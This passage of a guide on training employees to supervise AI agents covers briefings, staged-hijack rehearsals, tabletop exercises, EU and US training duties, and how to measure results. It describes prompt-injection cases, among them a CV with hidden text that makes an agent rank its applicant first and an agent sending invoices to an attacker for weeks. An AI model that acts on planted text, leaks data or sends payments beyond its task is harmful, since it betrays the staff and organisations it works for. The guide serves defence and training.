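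Nobody has measured either gain, so these results illustrate a method and should not go into a budget. The programme would match the briefing's cost per catch if it raised noticing by 12 points. A gain of that size is conceivable, since noticing was about 16 points higher with HAT-Lab's interrupting alert than with its one-time notice. But phishing training at UC San Diego Health reduced clicking by only about two points. The calculation also ignores other benefits training might have. An employee who disconnects a folder may prevent a leak without noticing an attack, and one who learns where to report may protect colleagues.

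The employer can catch more hijacks per hour of training by choosing who gets the longer programme. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 employees let agents handle inboxes, job applications or payments, and 30 of the 40 hijacks happen to them. A two-hour programme for those 200 takes 400 hours. If it adds the same two points, it catches 0.6 more hijacks a year at about 670 hours each, which is fewer hours per hijack than briefing the whole staff. Giving everyone the briefing and reminders, and only these 200 the programme, would take 1,133 hours, a little over a quarter of the time needed for a programme for all.

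### Who should get what

In the table, training depends on what an employee's agent can access and how much untrusted content it reads. Job titles are a poor guide, since a director's assistant may run an agent with more access than the director's agent has.

| Role | Agent's access | Exposure to untrusted content | Training | Retrain when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional user | Reads a few chosen files, can't send or change anything | Low | Briefing | The agent gets more access |
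| Regular user | Reads a mailbox or shared drive, only drafts replies | Moderate | Briefing and quarterly reminders | The agent can send or delete for the first time |
| Employee who delegates an inbox, recruitment or payments | Sends messages, changes records or ranks people | High | Briefing, reminders and a programme built on cases from the job | Someone adds a connector, the work process changes, or the department has an incident |
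| Approver of other people's agent actions | Can release a payment or message | Moderate, through the documents behind each request | Briefing and practice in refusing requests | The approval screen changes, or an approver lets a bad request through |
| Employee who connects tools | Decides what other people's agents can reach | High, through tool descriptions | Briefing and exercises in inspecting tools | A new type of add-on arrives, or a connected tool is compromised |

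An employee who fits two rows should get the training in both. New staff need the briefing before they get access to an agent, and those who change roles need the training for the new role before their agent gets its new permissions.

Retraining can usually be short. If the company connects its agents to the accounting system, the people affected need five minutes on what the agents can now do and which actions will require approval. They don't need another explanation of prompt injection. After an incident, the session should show what the employee saw at the time, with that person's consent and without naming them, because a real case involving a colleague holds attention better than an invented one.

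Quarterly reminders are a reasonable starting point because phishing knowledge lasted four months in one study and had faded by six. Each reminder should cover one action, such as disconnecting unused tools in March or finding the report button in June.

### A model ten-minute briefing

A manager or trainer can give this briefing in a team meeting, with everyone's agent open. An optional web page would be cheaper, but many employees would close it within seconds, as happened in the phishing trials.

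| Minutes | What the trainer says | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | "Your agent reads emails, web pages and files that strangers wrote. Some of that text can make it work for them, and you may never see it." | Listen |
| 1–2 | "This applicant hid a note in the CV in invisible type. The agent read it and put the applicant first." | Look for the note on the screen |
| 2–4 | "An agent can't leak a file it can't open. Here is what ours can read, and here is what it can send, change or delete." | Open the settings and disconnect one tool or folder they don't need today |
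| 4–5 | "Ask for one specific thing. 'List this week's invoices' is safer than 'Sort out my inbox'." | Rewrite a broad request of their own |
| 5–6 | "When it asks permission, check who gets what and whether you could undo it. If it has nothing to do with your task, refuse. Nobody will mind." | Decide on one sample request |
| 6–7 | "Before you act on anything that affects a payment, a contract, or someone's job or health, open the original. Don't ask the agent if it's sure." | Name one result in their own work that needs this check |
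| 7–9 | "If it does something odd, stop it, leave everything where it is and report it. Don't ask it to explain or tidy up. If it has made or prompted a payment, stop it and phone finance before anything else." | Find the stop button and the report button, and save the phone number |
| 9–10 | "Some attacks leave no sign, so you can do all this and still miss one. You won't be in trouble for a mistake you report promptly." | Ask questions |

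Access and reporting get two minutes each because staff use that time to do something whose effect lasts after they forget the session. The briefing doesn't explain how language models work. It also has no list of suspicious phrases, because employees rarely see the planted text. The trainer should change the examples to suit the team. For instance, a customer's email asking for a price list will be more familiar to a sales team than a CV.

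Before the session, the trainer needs to know what the agent can access and which number staff should call, and management has to agree to the promise made in the session's last minute.

### What employers and advisers were doing in late 2026

Much of the available advice was brief and general. In *How to follow AI security best practices at work*, published by the telecoms company Verizon in December, Nagarajan (2026) urges employees to use approved tools, verify AI output and understand the risks. An employer that passes this on still has to tell employees which tools it has approved and which output to verify.

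An employment lawyer's checklist in *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (Ohio Employer Law Blog, 2026) puts more of the burden on the employer. It starts with limiting access and keeping people involved in decisions such as rejecting applicants. Learning to spot signs of injection, such as a strangely enthusiastic recommendation, comes fifth. This order is sensible because the earlier measures still help when nobody spots an injection.

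The accountancy body ICAEW recommended longer preparation in its *Cyber roundup* (2026), which advised organisations in August to update staff training for AI agents with role-based content and scenarios from people's daily work. ICAEW based this advice on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and wrote that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. In those tests, a software maintainer caught an agent's attempt to insert malicious code. But the maintainer was a specialist whose job includes reviewing code, and the HAT-Lab results give little reason to expect the same of a busy office worker. Role-based scenarios are still a sound recommendation, although ICAEW's reason for them is doubtful.

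Geller's *Cybersecurity education in the AI era* (2026) likewise reports that training linked to a company's own risks produces better results than generic courses, and that some businesses use AI to personalise phishing simulations. The tailored pages at UC San Diego Health did no better than generic ones, but they were based on the last phishing email, not the person's job.

*Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a September survey of 209 security professionals by the publisher O'Reilly. Only 11% worried about prompt injection, while 49% worried about data leaking through commercial AI tools and the same share worried about staff trusting unchecked output. O'Reilly's Mike Loukides thought 11% was too low, citing a study that found text meant to trick AI systems in about 1% of CVs. At that rate, a recruiter with 60 applications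 would have about a 45% chance of receiving at least one such CV.

The survey results are also a reason for employers to settle their rules before they train anyone. At companies with a comprehensive AI policy, 17% of respondents said colleagues widely put sensitive data into unapproved tools, compared with 35% at companies with a basic policy. The difference may arise only because well-run companies have both better policies and more careful staff. Still, training on the approved agent does little for employees who use a different one that the security team doesn't know about and can't shut down.

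### What the law and standards require

In the EU, Article 4 of the AI Act requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their ...", meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 relaxed this duty (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

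The measures must take account of what staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. Lawmakers said that a strict obligation did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. The Digital Omnibus on AI was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and its new wording has applied since 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Older advice that employers must ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy is therefore out of date, although employers must still act.

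According to *AI literacy*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the AI Act's literacy duty applies to organisations of every size, including those that only use chatbots, and covers contractors who operate AI on their behalf. The law prescribes no format and requires no certificate, but the regulator recommends refresher training and records of what each measure covered, how long it took and who took part. It warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. The law firm CMS also mentions possible lawsuits by people affected in *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, where it expected national authorities to begin enforcing the Act in August 2026.

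Article 4 does not mention hijacks or set a number of hours, so an employer can use either format. The model briefing could count towards the duty but is unlikely to fulfil it alone, because the German regulator also expects a general understanding of AI and attention to the risks of each system. A general AI course might satisfy the regulator without covering how to stop an agent. Employers that use AI to screen job applicants also face the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which require trained people to oversee those systems. The 2026 amendment postponed these rules.

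*Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program* (Merritt, Hansche and colleagues, 2024) is the main US federal guide to security training. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as Special Publication 800-50 Revision 1 for federal agencies, but other organisations may also use it. It recommends basic training for all users and additional training for people with privileged access or significant security responsibilities. An employer could reasonably treat anyone who connects tools to agents as having privileged access, because that person decides what the agents can access.

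The guide supports a mixture of formats. After their initial training, ordinary users can meet later requirements through "one or more short ad hoc sessions" on recent attacks or policy changes. Events that may call for an update include security incidents, audit findings and new laws. The September 2024 guide lists the use of AI among its suggested topics, but its worked example covers only how staff find and use approved AI tools, not how they supervise an agent that can act for them. Its advice on measurement applies better to training on agents. Merritt and colleagues suggest testing employees before the training, immediately afterwards and three months later, and tracking whether they report incidents.

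## Rehearsing a hijack and measuring whether training works

The NIST guide suggests testing staff before and after training. Phishing programmes test staff with fake emails. The equivalent for agents is a staged hijack, in which employees work with an agent set up to misbehave and have a chance to stop it and report it.

No published trial appears to have trained employees to supervise agents, staged a hijack, and compared their performance with that of an untrained group. Training products already exist, though. Knostic's *Enterprise AI Security Training*, for example, offers a simulation platform that covers prompt injection. Buyers should ask vendors how trained staff performed compared with a control group.

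Besides HAT-Lab, the closest published experiment is the main study in *Looks Fine to Me*, in which 36 people did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted a defect in the agent's code that the automatic checks did not catch. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (28%) before this feedback and 18 of 35 (51%) after it. They did extra checks about as often as before, but targeted them better.

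This is the best sign so far that practice with feedback helps people supervise an agent. But everyone got the feedback, so the improvement may have come from getting used to the software. One participant also said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The improvement came within a single session, and nobody knows whether it would last a month.

### A 20-minute rehearsal

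An employer could rehearse a hijack with staff who let an agent handle their email. Each employee would work alone on two short tasks, and the agent would misbehave in one of them, chosen at random.

1. The trainer sets up a test account that can't reach anything real. It has a mailbox with a dozen invented emails, an invented list of 40 people attending an event, and no way to send mail outside. HAT-Lab gave each participant a fresh session of this kind. Li and colleagues distribute the platform as a package that needs only four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, so an employer with some technical help could adapt it.
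2. A programmer scripts the fault. The agent compares three venue quotes as asked. After opening the third, it shows the line "Sharing attendee list with venue partner" and counts through the names for two minutes. Nothing leaves the account. An attentive person must be able to see the fault, because an impossible test teaches very little.
3. The employee gets an ordinary task and a reason to finish it: "Choose a venue for under £3,000 and draft the booking email. You have seven minutes." The instructions don't mention security.
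4. The screen has the same stop and report buttons that staff use at work, since a special button would teach the wrong habit. Reports go to the usual team, with a label that only the team can see.
5. The trainer explains everything as soon as the second task ends. The employee sees the planted text, the moment the agent changed course, and what would have happened with real names. Anyone who missed the fault then replays those two minutes and presses both buttons.

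The replay matters because it lets people practice what they were told they should have done. No trial has compared rehearsals with and without a replay.

### Why the fault should be scripted

A trainer could instead plant a real injection in the test mailbox and wait for the agent to obey it, but this would mostly test the model. Dziemian and colleagues report that attacks posing as a game or simulation succeeded in 3.7% of 9,263 attempts in a public competition run by Gray Swan. At that rate, only about four in a hundred employees would see a hijack.

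Li and colleagues used live attacks in HAT-Lab, but they first tried each one ten times on six models and chose GPT-4o partly because the attacks worked on it most reliably. An exercise built this way stops working if the supplier replaces the model with one that resists the attack. Even when a live attack succeeds, the agent may word its messages differently for each employee, so some people get clearer clues than others.

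A mixed arrangement works better. An ordinary model handles the conversation, so employees can ask it anything, and fixed code triggers the fault at the same point each time and writes the accompanying message. The agent also needs a prepared answer to "Why did you do that?", because some employees will ask despite their training.

A scripted exercise can't show how well the employer's real agent resists attack. The security team should test that separately, without using employees to measure it.

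### A tabletop exercise for managers and the security team

Managers and the security team determine what happens after a report, and they can practise with a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through an invented incident. The Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) sets out a simple format: three to five people, one hour, and a facilitator who needs no technical expertise and introduces new facts at set times. Its three scenarios involve a misleading chatbot, a recruitment tool that may be unfair, and a grant application with false citations. The format also suits a scenario about a hijacked agent, though none of the three includes one.

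The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, writes that very few organisations have a documented response to discovering that attackers have been exploiting an AI assistant through prompt injection for three weeks. This scenario is a good premise for a rehearsal, and the table sets it out as a one-hour exercise.

| Minutes | What the facilitator says | What the group has to settle |
|---|---|---|
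| 0–10 | It is 3 pm on Friday. A purchasing assistant has refused an agent's request to forward invoices to an unknown address, and has stopped the agent. | Nothing yet (introduction and questions) |
| 10–20 | No new facts | Who receives the report, and who may switch the agent off? |
| 20–30 | The log shows that the agent sent invoices to the same address on 11 earlier days, starting three weeks ago. | What else has to stop, and how will purchasing work on Monday? |
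| 30–40 | The planted text is in a folder that 25 people's agents read. The supplier will delete the oldest logs on Sunday. | Who saves the logs tonight, and who searches for other copies? |
| 40–50 | Some invoices contain the home addresses of self-employed suppliers. | Has a legal deadline started, and who tells the suppliers? |
| 50–60 | No new facts | One to three actions, each with a name and a date |

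The National AI Centre advises facilitators to press for specifics. If somebody says "We would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is. The Centre also tells facilitators to avoid technical detail, which is right for managers but not for the security team. That team should run the scenario a second time and carry out some of the steps. For example, one person could revoke a test account's tokens while another calls the weekend number and a third times them both.

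An exercise can also test a written plan. CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, describes two exercises with companies and foreign partners in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. It used the second to test a draft playbook for AI incidents. An employer could test its shutdown procedure the same way, by handing out the draft and noting where people get stuck. CISA also offers customisable exercise packages with template objectives, scenarios and questions.

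### How a rehearsal can do harm

Punishment does the most obvious damage. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, warns that punishing people who fail phishing simulations can lead to stress, distrust and resentment. An employee disciplined after a rehearsal is unlikely to report a real hijack. Failure can be discouraging even without punishment. In *Simulated Stress*, Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues note concerns that simulated phishing makes some employees anxious or less confident that they can cope, and anxiety and confidence both affect how well people learn.

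CREST argues that employees who aren't told about simulations feel under surveillance when they find out, and come to see the security team as the enemy. But an employee who knows that the agent will misbehave today is no longer doing a realistic task. The usual compromise is to announce the programme but withhold the date and scenario. In the six-week phishing experiment by Lain and colleagues, employees knew that their company ran tests but not that they were in a study. They received a full explanation afterwards and had 60 days to withdraw their data, which only 14 did.

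HAT-Lab's participants volunteered, could leave at any time, and learned about the deception at the end. Employees can't refuse their employer as freely, so a signed consent form isn't enough. The employer should tell everyone in advance that some sessions this year will include a staged fault, let people decline without giving a reason, and promise that managers will see only group results. It should also discuss the plan with staff representatives and whoever handles data protection.

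*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a large organisation where a small committee met before each phishing simulation to reduce its psychological impact. Before an agent rehearsal, such a committee could veto a scenario about redundancies in a department that expects them.

A rehearsal can also cause needless alarm. If staff have learned to phone finance as soon as an agent makes a payment, a staged payment could lead to a real call to the bank. The scenario should therefore avoid payments, and the security team and any outside IT firm should know the date. Staff should know that rehearsals take place only in the test account, so that nobody dismisses a real hijack as a drill.

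The opposite danger is that failure without consequences emboldens people, as Hydari and colleagues suspect happens in phishing training. Lain and colleagues interviewed some employees who had become overconfident because mistakes in tests had no repercussions, and others who thought the training page meant that the IT department had blocked a real attack. To prevent both misunderstandings and give the failure some weight without a penalty, the immediate explanation should state that this was an exercise, that nothing blocked the attack, and that with real data a stranger would now have 40 names.

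### What to measure

In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, Zeltser argues that exercises should measure whether employees reported the odd behaviour, not whether they "fell for it". Four measures cover most of what an employer needs.

| Measure | How to count it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate | Share of people shown the fault who report it by the normal route | People who report everything |
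| Time to first report | Minutes from the fault to the group's earliest report | Bigger groups produce an early report by chance, so the groups must be the same size |
| Correct stopping | Share who stop the agent before it has shared the last name | A fault that finishes too quickly for anyone to react |
| False reports | Share who report the task in which the agent behaved properly | A clean task that contains a real mistake |

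The reporting rate for hijacks can mislead if false reports aren't also counted. Suppose trained employees report 30% of staged hijacks and 20% of clean tasks, while untrained employees report 15% and 5%. Training has doubled the reporting rate for hijacks, but the gap between hijacks and clean tasks is ten percentage points in both groups. The trained employees may have become more likely to report any task, hijacked or not.

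How much people check is also a poor measure of whether training works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but fixed only 28 of the defects. In five tasks, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

Quiz scores are easier to collect but are much weaker evidence that training works, and completion rates are weaker still. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) reports average scores of 93 for people trained with its own system, 85 for a commercial course and 82 for no training. Untrained people already knew most of the answers, and the scores don't measure how any of them would handle a suspicious email when busy.

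Self-reports are no better. Many HAT-Lab participants promised to be more careful, but nobody checked whether they were. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who missed a hidden defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. The share of defects participants fixed nearly doubled between the two halves of the session while their average confidence barely changed, so a survey would have missed both the failures and the improvement.

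### Keeping the difficulty the same

The test given after training has to be as hard as the one given before it, which is difficult to judge just by looking at the tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another, a difference that had not shown up in the researchers' pilot.

Reusing the same scenario keeps the difficulty constant, but people remember it. The alternative is to write two versions, such as a venue booking and a catering order, with the same kind of fault, equally visible and shown for the same length of time. Half of each group gets the first version and half gets the second, so if one is harder, it affects the trained and untrained groups equally.

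The first test should come about a month after the course, because a test the same afternoon may measure little more than brief alertness. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

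### A fair test

The employer lists everyone who uses an agent, shuffles the list with a spreadsheet, and trains the first half now. The second half is the control group and gets the same training when the study ends. Before starting, the employer writes down which of the four measures will decide the result, to avoid picking whichever looks best afterward.

The comparison needs to include everyone assigned to training, even those who never attended. Otherwise, it would compare conscientious people with a control group that includes both conscientious and careless people.

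The immediate explanation complicates the repeat test, because it teaches the control group what a hijack looks like. Lain and colleagues avoided this by waiting until the end of the experiment to tell untrained employees that they had failed, but that is harder to justify in a six-month study. A kinder design tests each person only once. Half of each group does the rehearsal one month after the training and the other half at six months, by which time the benefit of phishing courses has usually faded. Everyone gets an explanation the same day.

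People who have done the rehearsal will talk about it, so if colleagues share an office, the employer can assign whole teams to training instead of individuals. This takes more people, because teammates tend to behave alike. Assigning teams multiplies the number needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the team size and *r* measures how similar teammates are. With teams of ten and a modest *r* of 0.05, the employer needs 1.45 times as many people.

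### How many people a test needs

The smaller the improvement, the more people it takes to tell it from chance. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real (the power). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

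The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For a rise in reporting from 10% to 20%, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 196 people. For a fall in failures from 10% to 8.3%, it gives 7.84 × 0.166 ÷ 0.000289, or about 4,500.

| Change to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Reporting rises from 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| Reporting rises from 4.3% to 8.6% | about 510 |
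| Reporting rises from 10% to 15% | about 680 |
| Failures fall from 10% to 8.3% | about 4,500 |

The last row is a drop of 1.7 points, the size of the benefit from embedded training at UC San Diego Health. Few employers could detect an effect that small, and if a vendor claims to have found one in a pilot with 60 people, the result is probably noise. A test could more realistically aim to detect a doubling of a 10% reporting rate, which would also be worth more to the employer.

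These numbers are for a single test. Testing different people at one month and at six months takes two groups of 200 each time, or 800 employees in all. If a quarter of those invited don't take part, the employer has to invite nearly 1,070. Assigning whole teams rather than individuals would raise the total.

### What a firm of 150 people can do instead

With 75 people in each group, a firm would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 10% to 20%. The rate would have to rise to about 27% for the firm to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. The firm should train everybody at once, because a trial would leave half its staff untrained and a disappointing result would teach it very little about the training.

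Small rehearsals are useful for finding obstacles. If one employee in five can't find the stop button, a session with ten people has an 89% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The firm can then move the button or change the instructions, and repeat the session with ten other people. The firm should also record how long the first report took to reach somebody who could act on it, since a report that sits unread for three hours is a fault in the process, regardless of the training.

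Several similar firms could also run one test together. Three firms with 150 employees each could form two groups of 225, enough for a single test of whether reporting doubles. Each firm would have to divide its own staff at random between the trained and control groups, because if one firm supplied the trained group and another the control group, any difference between the firms would look like an effect of training. A trade association or a shared IT supplier could write the scenario once and collect the results without names.
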